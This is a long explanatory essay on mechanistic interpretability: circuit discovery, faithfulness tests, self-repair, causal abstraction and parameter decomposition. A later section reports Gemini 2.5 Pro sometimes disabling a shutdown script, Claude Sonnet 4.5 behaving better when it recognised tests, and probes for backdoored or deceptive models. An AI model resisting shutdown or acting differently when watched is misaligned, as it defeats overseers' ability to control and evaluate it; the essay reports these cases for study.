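### How researchers find a circuit

To search for a circuit, a researcher first chooses a task, which consists of a set of prompts and a score. In Shi and colleagues' example, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and endings later than 73 score higher. The researcher also needs replacement values for everything outside the circuit, such as the activations from a similar prompt that says 1901 instead of 1973.

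Then comes pruning. ACDC, an automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, goes through the edges and removes an edge $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if

$$\text{KL}\left(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus \{e\}}\right) < \tau$$

The left side measures how far the predictions without that edge are from the full model's. The researcher picks the threshold $\tau$. When Bayat Makou and colleagues raised or lowered it by one step, their circuits changed in size by a factor of about two to three.

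Testing every edge this way is slow in a large model, so faster methods estimate the effects. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two of these methods on six tasks and five models. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. So the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

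The choice of replacement value can change which edges count as part of a circuit, even when the network's workings are fully known. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which has two "ground truth" circuits depending on the replacement value. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries useful information only about each token's position. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so under this test the edge isn't in the circuit. But replacing it with zero destroys the position information, so under that test the edge is in the circuit.

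### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The task is to finish a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. One way to get it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking for attention heads that affected the answer and then for heads that affected those. They found 26 heads in seven classes. The three main classes match the steps of the algorithm:

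- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
- S-inhibition heads reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John". (S is for "subject".)
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes previous token heads, induction heads (which detect repeated sequences), backup name movers, and negative name movers (which make the right answer less likely).

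"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit by replacing the activation of each head outside it with that head's average activation on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The full model averaged 3.56, and the circuit alone achieved 87% of this.

Circuits are often larger than they sound. Wang and colleagues give the size of their circuit in GPT-2 small as 1.1% of the model, but that counts pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or about 18%. They also left the MLP layers in place, and the model can't do the task without them.

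The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting duplicates, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% normally. Repeating "John" instead had no such effect. They admit that somebody could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but the result is still better evidence for the circuit than a high score on the sentences used to find it.

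### Faithfulness and other tests

The figure of 87% is a faithfulness score, a measure of how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. If $d_C$ is the circuit's logit difference and $d_M$ is the full model's, the score as a percentage is

$$100 \cdot \frac{d_C}{d_M}$$

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in several other reasonable ways. When they removed individual edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than GPT-2 did. They consider this worrying because the edge test most closely matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Removing heads at every token position, including those where the circuit uses them, lowered the score.

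Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first, then dividing the circuit's average by the model's, gives a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real prompts, individual scores varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent.

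Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different replacements test different things. Zero ablation also removes the step that determines that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include that step to pass. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences leaves it in place. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task can't be separated from the ablation method. But this doesn't justify sensitivity to the order of averaging.

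Shi and colleagues tested whether six published circuits met three strict conditions. The circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often, removing the circuit should leave nothing that predicts the model's performance, and every edge should be necessary. Two circuits in compiled networks met all three conditions. In toy transformers, a circuit for repeating sequences met two conditions, and a circuit for completing Python documentation met one. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, both from GPT-2 small, met none. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

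These conditions are very demanding, and a circuit can fail them without being arbitrary. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. The evidence supports the claim that these heads and edges matter a great deal for the task, but not that they are exactly the part of the network that does it.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, took over the copying. They guessed that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout.

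Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text. The repair is usually incomplete, varies from prompt to prompt and sometimes overshoots. One cause is a final step that rescales the residual stream, which makes the remaining contributions count for more when one is missing. In the indirect-object task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to two negative heads. These heads normally suppress names that earlier heads have copied, so they suppress less once the name movers are removed.

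Self-repair is a problem for the idea of separable parts. If a head contributes 10 units to the score and the rest of the network restores 8 after its removal, ablation lowers the score by only 2. That drop reflects both the head's contribution and the network's response to losing it. Someone who prunes components one at a time can therefore discard a head that contributes most of the score on ordinary prompts.

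### Two paths that carry the same number

A small example shows why a network may have no single circuit for a behaviour. Suppose a network copies a positive number $x$ along two paths, $p$ and $q$, and outputs the larger:

$$p = x, \qquad q = x, \qquad \text{output} = \max(p, q)$$

If we set $p$ to zero, the output is $\max(0, x) = x$, so removing $p$ changes nothing. The same is true of $q$. Removing both changes the output to zero. Either path alone therefore suffices, and neither can be made smaller, so there are two minimal circuits. A pruning method will discard whichever path it tries to remove first and keep the other.

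This network has two interchangeable paths, so it has no unique minimal subgraph to call "the" circuit. More evidence wouldn't help us choose between them, because we already know everything about the network.

Even the claim that neither path matters on its own depends on the replacement value. When $x$ is 3, replacing $p$ with 5, its value on some other input, changes the output to $\max(5, 3) = 5$. Replacing $q$ with 5 has the same effect, so this method would keep both paths.

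Wang and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which two identical circuits feed into an OR operation, and argue that an explanation should include both, a requirement they call completeness. To test it, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The two did equally badly for most sets of heads, but a targeted search found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, or 87% of its original value. So the indirect-object circuit also leaves out parts that can do the job.

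*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalises the point. The smallest faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate, and any edge will do. A network with ten separate OR gates of two edges each therefore has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, smallest faithful circuits. The smallest complete circuit avoids this ambiguity because it needs every edge of each OR gate, but it needs only one edge from each AND gate, and again any edge will do.

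### How many circuits fit the same behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. There were on average about 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 interpretations across all 85 circuits.

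The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which gives some hope that models that have to use their capacity efficiently will have fewer interpretations.

The figure of 85 may overstate how many distinct circuits there were, because a perfect circuit didn't have to be minimal and could be another one with unneeded parts added. Méloux and colleagues report, however, that preferring simpler circuits didn't single out one explanation. They also ask whether uniqueness matters, since several explanations may serve equally well if the aim is to predict or control a network. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't fit with the phrase "the circuit", which implies that there is only one.

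Bayat Makou and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in real language models. In their main task, the model had to copy a word. Given a sequence like A B C D, then other words, then A B C, it should predict D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words in some runs and rare words in others, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits differed, and those for rare words were larger, which could suggest that the models handle rare words in a special way.

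Searches with rare words and with common words produced different circuits, but so did repeated searches with words of the same frequency. The edges that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

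These models seem to have a common core surrounded by edges that a search may or may not include. This is much better for circuit research than 45,543 conflicting interpretations, but a single search couldn't identify the core. A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how strictly researchers test it. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, as many studies do, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges.

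### One part, many jobs

A phrase like "the addition circuit" suggests that part of the network is there to do addition. Li and Subramani tested this by removing the circuit for each of six tasks and measuring the damage to all six. When circuits were made of attention heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit with one search method, and 5.4 points more with the other. In one model, Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers.

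Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they were inconsistent across prompts. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and layers. A preliminary test with SAE latents in Gemma 2 gave results close to those for neurons.

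The large components still matter, since removing them did serious damage on most tasks. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so it is unlikely to have a single job. Sharkey and colleagues note in their review that attention heads can have several functions too. Researchers first described induction heads as predicting the next token in a repeated sequence, but in the indirect-object circuit these heads mark the position of a repeated name.

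### Circuits in a substitute model

The word gained another meaning when *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps behind a model's output on one prompt. Most of the nodes are entries in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds a layer's activations, while a cross-layer transcoder learns to imitate the outputs of the MLP layers, and each of its entries can contribute to several layers.

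Ameisen and colleagues replace the original network's MLP layers with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. Their best replacement model for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they add back the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original. The output then matches the original's exactly, but only because of these corrections, so the match isn't evidence that the replacement model follows the same steps as the original.

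With attention frozen, the direct effect of one entry $s$ on another entry $t$ is simply

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The full graph can have millions of edges, so they prune it. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

In one example, the model is asked for the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given. The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to entries for saying their first letters, and from there to the output "DAG". "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by affecting where the model attends, which the graph can't explain because the attention patterns are frozen.

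They acknowledge the main limitation, which is that the substitute "may use different mechanisms from the underlying model". They therefore change activations in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. The effects generally match qualitatively, with some deviations. This is evidence about the original model, but only for the connections they tested.

The new usage spread quickly. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which describes software for making these graphs, uses the phrase "full circuit / attribution graph" as if the two were the same. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe work by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to reproduce and extend this kind of circuit tracing. But an attribution graph is a claim about how a substitute model reaches one answer, while the indirect-object circuit is a claim about particular heads in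 GPT-2 over a whole family of sentences. It takes further experiments to support a claim about the original model from an attribution graph.

### Whether the algorithm is more stable than the parts

A common reply to these problems is that the parts matter less than the algorithm they implement. Hu and colleagues point out that the algorithms researchers find in circuits stay fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different components implement them. Much of the evidence comes from Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed circuits for tasks such as indirect-object identification through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost their roles, but the overall algorithm remained.

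This is a good reason to think that such circuits are more than accidents of one search, but it supports a different claim from the one in the wiring diagram. If the heads can change while the algorithm stays the same, the algorithm is the stronger candidate for a general finding, and the list of heads is a local detail.

The evidence that different tasks share an algorithm is weaker. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the circuits for identifying indirect objects and for a task about coloured objects shared about 78% of their attention heads. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between circuits for unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, so shared parts don't necessarily mean a shared algorithm.

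Whether the algorithm stays the same also depends on how much detail the description includes. Franco and colleagues found that the same name mover head could carry entirely different internal signals for different sentence templates while still moving the name. The algorithm is the same for every template if it is described as "copy the name that occurs once", but a description that included the signals would give several algorithms.

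## "Mechanism" and "mechanistic": from causal explanation to any look inside

"Copy the name that occurs once" describes an algorithm that many different machines could carry out. Calling something a mechanism makes the stronger claim that particular parts of this network, doing particular things in a particular order, produce the behaviour. Biologists routinely make such claims, and philosophers of science have worked out in some detail what they involve.

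### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

In the best-known definition, from *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), a mechanism consists of entities and activities, arranged in a way that regularly turns a starting condition into a finishing one. One of the paper's examples is how a nerve cell signals to its neighbour. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. The arrangement matters too, because the cells have to be close together and the steps have to happen in order.

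Machamer and colleagues insist on activities because a list of parts explains very little. Penicillin, for example, cures pneumonia only through what it does. They also want an explanation without gaps. If a mechanism runs A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is.

Jim Woodward's work on causation connects this to experiments. On his account, roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Carl Craver applied the idea to parts in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and starting the behaviour changes what the part does. The second condition is meant to exclude cases like the heart, which isn't part of how people solve crosswords even though stopping someone's heart will stop them doing one.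 An ablation experiment on a neural network tests only the first condition, so it can pick out components that the behaviour depends on but that aren't part of its mechanism.

### What an interpretability result would have to show

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study trained networks as biologists study organisms. This involves breaking a behaviour into smaller functions (decomposition), assigning each function to a part (localisation), and rebuilding the system from the resulting account (recomposition). They also argue that researchers should combine several kinds of evidence and rule out rival explanations.

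Kästner and Crook's model case is the work by Olah and colleagues on curve detectors in InceptionV1. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe it in two sentences. Simple edge filters feed neurons for lines and rough curves, which feed the neurons for curves. To test whether these neurons instead recognised a few particular curved objects, the team used artificial images and found that they responded to curves of any colour, whether or not the shape was filled in. Kästner and Crook found the most convincing step to be recomposing the circuit with handmade weights, which would probably have failed if the account had been wrong.

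Few results about language models meet this standard. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small comes fairly close, because Wang and colleagues showed that its main heads matter and described what they do. But the circuit also needs the MLP layers, which they left in place but didn't explain, so the causal account is incomplete. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, make a similar point about induction heads. These heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came next. That doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it. Some researchers would reserve "mechanistic" for a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the field's early work.

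Ablation scores alone can be misleading about activities. The forum post *mech interp lacks good paradigms* mentions a well-known thought experiment about using such methods on a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran a version of it in 2017 on a simulated chip that could play three video games. Removing certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong from starting but not the other two games. Calling these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be silly, since they do general jobs such as arithmetic that the other games happened not to need in the same way.

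### How the word widened

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of articles that he and other OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, then the dominant way to interpret image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a classification. Researchers had started to distrust these maps, partly because randomizing layers of the network barely changed some of them. A circuit is also supposed to show what the network did with the pixels, which even a good saliency map doesn't.

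Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability in 2021, comparing it to turning compiled software back into readable source code. This requires looking inside the network, and over time many people came to treat looking inside as enough to make work mechanistic. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished four senses of "mechanistic". The last two columns of the table show how each sense applies to a probe with no supporting intervention and to a saliency map.

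| Sense | What makes research "mechanistic" | Untested probe | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | It finds causal mechanisms inside the network | No | No |
| Broad technical | It describes the network's activations or weights | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | It comes from the mechanistic interpretability community | Depends who made it | Depends who made it |
| Broad cultural | It is interpretability research of any kind | Yes | Yes |

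In the broadest sense, then, the word covers the saliency maps that Olah coined it to exclude.

The cultural senses grew out of a split between two groups. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016. When Olah's former OpenAI colleagues turned from images to language in 2021, a separate community grew up around their work, with close ties to AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the new community often reinvented the older group's methods and rediscovered its findings. The older group later began to adopt the label "mechanistic" too, partly because funding and attention had moved towards it. In these senses, the label identifies who did the research and implies no theoretical commitments about networks.

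Some researchers have tried to restore a strict meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are model-level, ontic (about what is really in the model), causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. But common usage has become looser. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which uses "mechanistic" to mean "about model internals" and "interpretability" to mean understanding or explaining a model's behaviour. A probe easily meets this definition. A later guide for newcomers, *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, quotes the definition and explains that the older project is now called "ambitious mech interp". What people now call "mech interp" used to be called "transparency techniques". One reader replied that using the word "mechanistic" for probes that have nothing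 to do with mechanisms seemed "perverse".

The DeepMind team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Its "pragmatic" approach is to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. For instance, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions caused the behavior, and changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied.

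This work didn't require anyone to look at an activation, so it wasn't mechanistic interpretability even in the loose sense. Asked whether its approach is really "mech interp", the team answers no and adds that "semantics are unimportant here". That is sensible advice for choosing a project, but less helpful to someone trying to work out what a published claim means.

The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, now thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is a little more cautious and says that ambitious goals might still be achieved with enough time and investment.

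### How a claim about deception changed its meaning

*What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?* gives an example of why this matters. Older texts sometimes say that mechanistic interpretability would let us detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later.

In the older sense of the term, this means that if researchers could break a model's computation into parts that people understand, they could either find the deceptive part or check every part and conclude that there wasn't one. Nobody can do this yet for a large language model, so the claim is about what researchers could do if the science advanced that far.

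In the newer sense, it means only that measuring or changing the model's internals in some way helps to catch deception. Some evidence for this already exists, such as the probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for a model with a planted backdoor. Another example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become better at recognising tests and whose rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know the mechanism to get this useful result.

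But a tool that catches some cases may still miss others. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by picking up explicit thoughts like "I should lie now", and then fail on real strategic deception. So the newer claim is easier to support, but it gives much less reassurance when the tool finds nothing. Someone who reads an old promise and a new probe result under the same name could easily think researchers had kept the promise. Conversely, if complete reverse-engineering failed, they could wrongly conclude that probes are useless.

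### Whether there is one true decomposition

The older project needs a way to divide a network into parts. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints", a metaphor from Plato, who compared a good thinker to a butcher who cuts at the joints. Williams and colleagues object that the metaphor assumes that there are joints and that everyone should cut in the same places. They call this the assumption of the "One True Decomposition".

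When a larger SAE dictionary splits one latent into several, this looks like a failure of the method only to people who assume there is a correct number of latents to find.

Williams and colleagues prefer pluralism, the view that science often needs several models of the same thing for different purposes. One neuroscientist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step in a larger mechanism. Another may ask how the firing works and describe ion channels opening and closing. Both describe mechanisms, and neither level is the real one. Similarly, one decomposition of a language model might be best for controlling its outputs and another for understanding how it generalises. We should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

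If a decomposition only has to be useful for some purpose, it is unclear whether it can ever be wrong. Philosophers have raised a similar objection to mechanistic explanation in general. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that its defenders haven't adequately explained what makes some parts or levels the right ones.

A small example suggests that pluralism is compatible with this. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It has two hidden neurons, one holding $a + b$ and the other holding $c$, and its output is their sum. "It adds three numbers", "it adds $a$ and $b$, then adds $c$" and a full list of the weights are all accurate descriptions. They describe the network at different levels and are consistent with each other.

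Now consider "it adds $b$ and $c$, then adds $a$". This predicts the right output for every input, but it is wrong about the network. To see this, run the network on (1, 2, 3) and then on (4, 5, 7). Take the intermediate sum from the second run and put it into the first:

- The correct description predicts $(4 + 5) + 3 = 12$, and replacing the first hidden neuron's value does give 12.
- The wrong description predicts $1 + (5 + 7) = 13$. Replacing the other neuron's value gives 10, and replacing both gives 16, so no swap gives 13.

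A decomposition implies what would happen if someone changed one of its parts, so it can be wrong whatever its intended use. The wrong description in the example perfectly predicts ordinary behaviour and fails only under intervention, which shows that a description can meet one of the criteria offered by Williams and colleagues but fail another. A pluralist should therefore say which interventions a decomposition has to get right, because otherwise "useful" is too weak a test.

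### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this kind of swap into a general theory. Atticus Geiger and colleagues propose it as a foundation for the field in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and warn against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with the model's internal workings. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if you can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two match. Changing the network and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

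A network rarely keeps each variable in a neuron of its own. Researchers therefore pass a layer's activations through a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and convert back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\Big(\big[\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})_S,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\bar S}\,\big]\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of coordinates that stand for the variable, and $\bar S$ is the rest. The values in $S$ come from one run of the network and those in $\bar S$ from another. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

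Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that computes the same outputs. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations.

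The adding network helps show why. Suppose it has a third hidden neuron that stores $b$ and that the output ignores. The hidden layer now contains enough information to work out all three inputs, so a map can describe it using $b + c$, $a$ and $b$ instead. We can then repeat the earlier experiment by replacing $b + c$ with 12 while keeping $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. Converting these values back sets the three neurons to 3, 10 and 2, and the output is $3 + 10 = 13$. The wrong description also predicts $1 + 12 = 13$, so it now passes the test because of a neuron that has no effect on the output.

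A linear map is enough here because the network only adds. Limiting researchers to linear maps generally makes such tricks much harder, but it doesn't rule out all of them.

The experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the problem also arises in practice. With a sufficiently flexible map, untrained language models with random weights scored 100% on the indirect-object task. The smallest Pythia models also matched an algorithm for the task, even though they couldn't do the task. Earlier researchers had found that the first layer of another network was the easiest to match to their algorithm, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps.

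Encouragingly, as training went on, a simpler map was enough for a perfect score. This suggests that a good match through a simple map is evidence about what the network learned, whereas a complicated map, like a powerful probe, may produce most of the match itself. Sutter and colleagues say that there is no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map without an assumption about how networks encode information. For most researchers that assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Causal abstraction can therefore make a claim about mechanisms precise, but the claim still depends on a theoretical assumption.

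### Parameter decomposition

Another approach looks for mechanisms in the weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's parameters into components that add up to the original parameters. They try to make each component as simple as possible and to use as few as possible on any one input. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, it shouldn't need that fact to answer a question about tax, so we should be able to remove the corresponding component without changing that answer.

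Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as approximately a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece measures the incoming activation along $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. A separate network estimates which pieces matter for each token. Training then removes combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces, including those chosen to change the output the most, and penalises any change. This is a harder test than removing all of them together, because the effects of two removals can cancel out.

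The pieces showed less splitting than the entries of comparable transcoders. The researchers also used their findings to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons, which is good evidence that they understood at least that part of the model.

The choice of data affects what this method counts as a mechanism. Suppose a layer simply copies two numbers. Its weight matrix is the identity, which can be written as the sum of two pieces along the axes or of two along the diagonals:

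$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

If only one of the two numbers is ever nonzero, each input needs one axis piece but both diagonal pieces, so the method selects the axes. If the two numbers are always equal or always opposite, it selects the diagonals. The weights are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the mechanisms on their own. This is reasonable if, as the philosophers say, a mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour.

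"Mechanism" also refers to something smaller here than it does for Machamer and colleagues. A component is like one of their entities together with its activity. Researchers work out the organisation afterwards, when they trace how components affect one another.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that components with all the right properties would be strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They also assume that a network has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs.

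Compute is a more practical problem. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey say that the full method needs vast amounts of it for large models. Their other version uses less and recovers only the components that handle chosen inputs, such as code for styling web pages.

### Whether the field already has a paradigm

People often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it doesn't yet have the shared concepts and methods that Kuhn thought a mature science needs. Lee Sharkey, who works on parameter decomposition, disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). He thinks the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of using neural networks to study the mind. This paradigm includes the idea that networks represent things across many neurons, and methods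 such as looking for the inputs that most excite a neuron, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were doing with living brains in 1959.

Within this paradigm Sharkey sees two "waves". The first studied individual neurons and struggled because many of them were polysemantic. The second, from about 2022, turned to sparse dictionaries, and he thinks it is now in crisis too. Latents split and absorb one another, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of "feature". He tentatively suggests that parameter decomposition could start a third wave, in which mechanisms would be the basic units and a feature would be a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

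This would tidy up the vocabulary only if "mechanism" is clearer than "feature", and the footnote in the later paper shows that even its supporters have doubts. Sharkey also admits that the history is subjective. He says that calling the field pre-paradigmatic could be quite reasonable if we see it as a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience.

Sharkey's opponents may disagree with him less than their titles suggest. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* raises the concern that we may not have good enough mental abstractions to understand what we find in networks. A field can share concepts and methods that aren't good enough, and Sharkey himself says he is unhappy with the ones mechanistic interpretability inherited.

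### The charge of reductionism

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They think the word "mechanistic" suggests clockwork, while neural networks are complex systems, more like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. They would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to measure and control a model's behaviour, an approach called representation engineering.

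Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic explanation doesn't favour the smallest parts. A mechanism can have whole organs as its components, and those organs have mechanisms of their own. The weather example doesn't help the critics much either. *Causal Abstraction* mentions weather patterns among the things researchers have already analysed with its methods, because the theory allows high-level causes. Kästner and Crook even count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability, so on that point the two sides seem to disagree mainly about the word "mechanistic".

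That reply doesn't address the article's separate argument about compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could explain the model's behaviour, the model probably didn't need to be so large. A short summary will also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Explaining the model at a higher level doesn't solve this and may make it worse.

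Kästner and Crook answer a similar worry by pointing out that patterns recur within a network, so an explanation doesn't have to cover every parameter separately. The curve circuit supports this, since two sentences capture much of what its 50,000 parameters do. But we can't infer from one well-understood circuit how much of a language model can be summarised so briefly. A short explanation of one behaviour can also be accurate even if the whole model has no short explanation. The compression argument is therefore much stronger against the ambitious project than against explaining particular behaviours.

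Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that the practical benefits have been "roughly nonexistent". They cite a study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Christopher Potts defends the record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, with examples such as the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for another type of language model. Some of his other examples are mechanistic only in a broad sense. One is a 2013 method for attributing a classifier's decisions, which helped its inventors build a better image classifier. These broader examples are good evidence that studying networks is useful, but they don't show that reverse-engineering them is.

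Researchers can also explain networks without describing the mechanisms inside any particular one. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a "learning mechanics" that would predict broad statistics of how networks train and perform. They expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to help each other, and compare the first to physics and the second to biology. Although "mechanics" sounds like "mechanism", a law relating a model's size to its error wouldn't be a mechanism in the philosophers' sense, because it doesn't specify which parts do what.

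## "Representation": information present and information used

An account of a mechanism often includes claims about what its parts stand for. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, for example, some heads pass on the information that "John" has already occurred, so their activations must stand for a fact about the sentence. Researchers call such states representations, but they also use the word in a much weaker sense.

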